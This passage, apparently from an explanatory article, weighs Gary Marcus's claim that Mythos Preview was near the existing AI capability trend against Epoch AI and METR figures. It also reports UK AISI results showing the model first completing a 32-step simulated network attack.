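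Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos Preview was near the existing trend. Broad measures give his view some support. On Epoch AI's index, a trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have put the frontier at about 160 in April 2026, and Astra reached 167 in September. If Mythos Preview had already matched Astra in April, it would have been 7 points, or between five and six months, ahead of the trend. A bigger jump would have required Mythos Preview to be better overall than Astra, which OpenAI released five months later. METR's figure of at least 16 hours is also compatible with Marcus's view but can't confirm it.

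UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network shows how both sides can be right. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The change in the average number of steps completed was much smaller, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

Someone following the average could have predicted roughly when a model would first complete an attack, though not the exact month. No model completed any attacks until April 2026, when one model completed three in ten. Marcus's argument is about the pace of general ability, and it holds up reasonably well there. But a company defending its network has more reason to care about completed attacks, and by that measure one new model was enough to change its situation.
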